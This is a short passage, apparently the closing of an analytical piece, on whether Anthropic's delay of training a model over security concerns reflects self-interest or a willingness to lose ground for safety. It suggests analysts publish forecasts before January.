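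The next chance to test these explanations comes in January. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security. An analyst who thinks the delay was ordinary self-interest should expect training to start roughly on time, particularly if a competitor releases a stronger model first. An analyst who thinks Anthropic is willing to lose ground for the sake of safety should consider a longer delay a real possibility, even under that pressure. Either forecast is more useful if the analyst publishes it before January.
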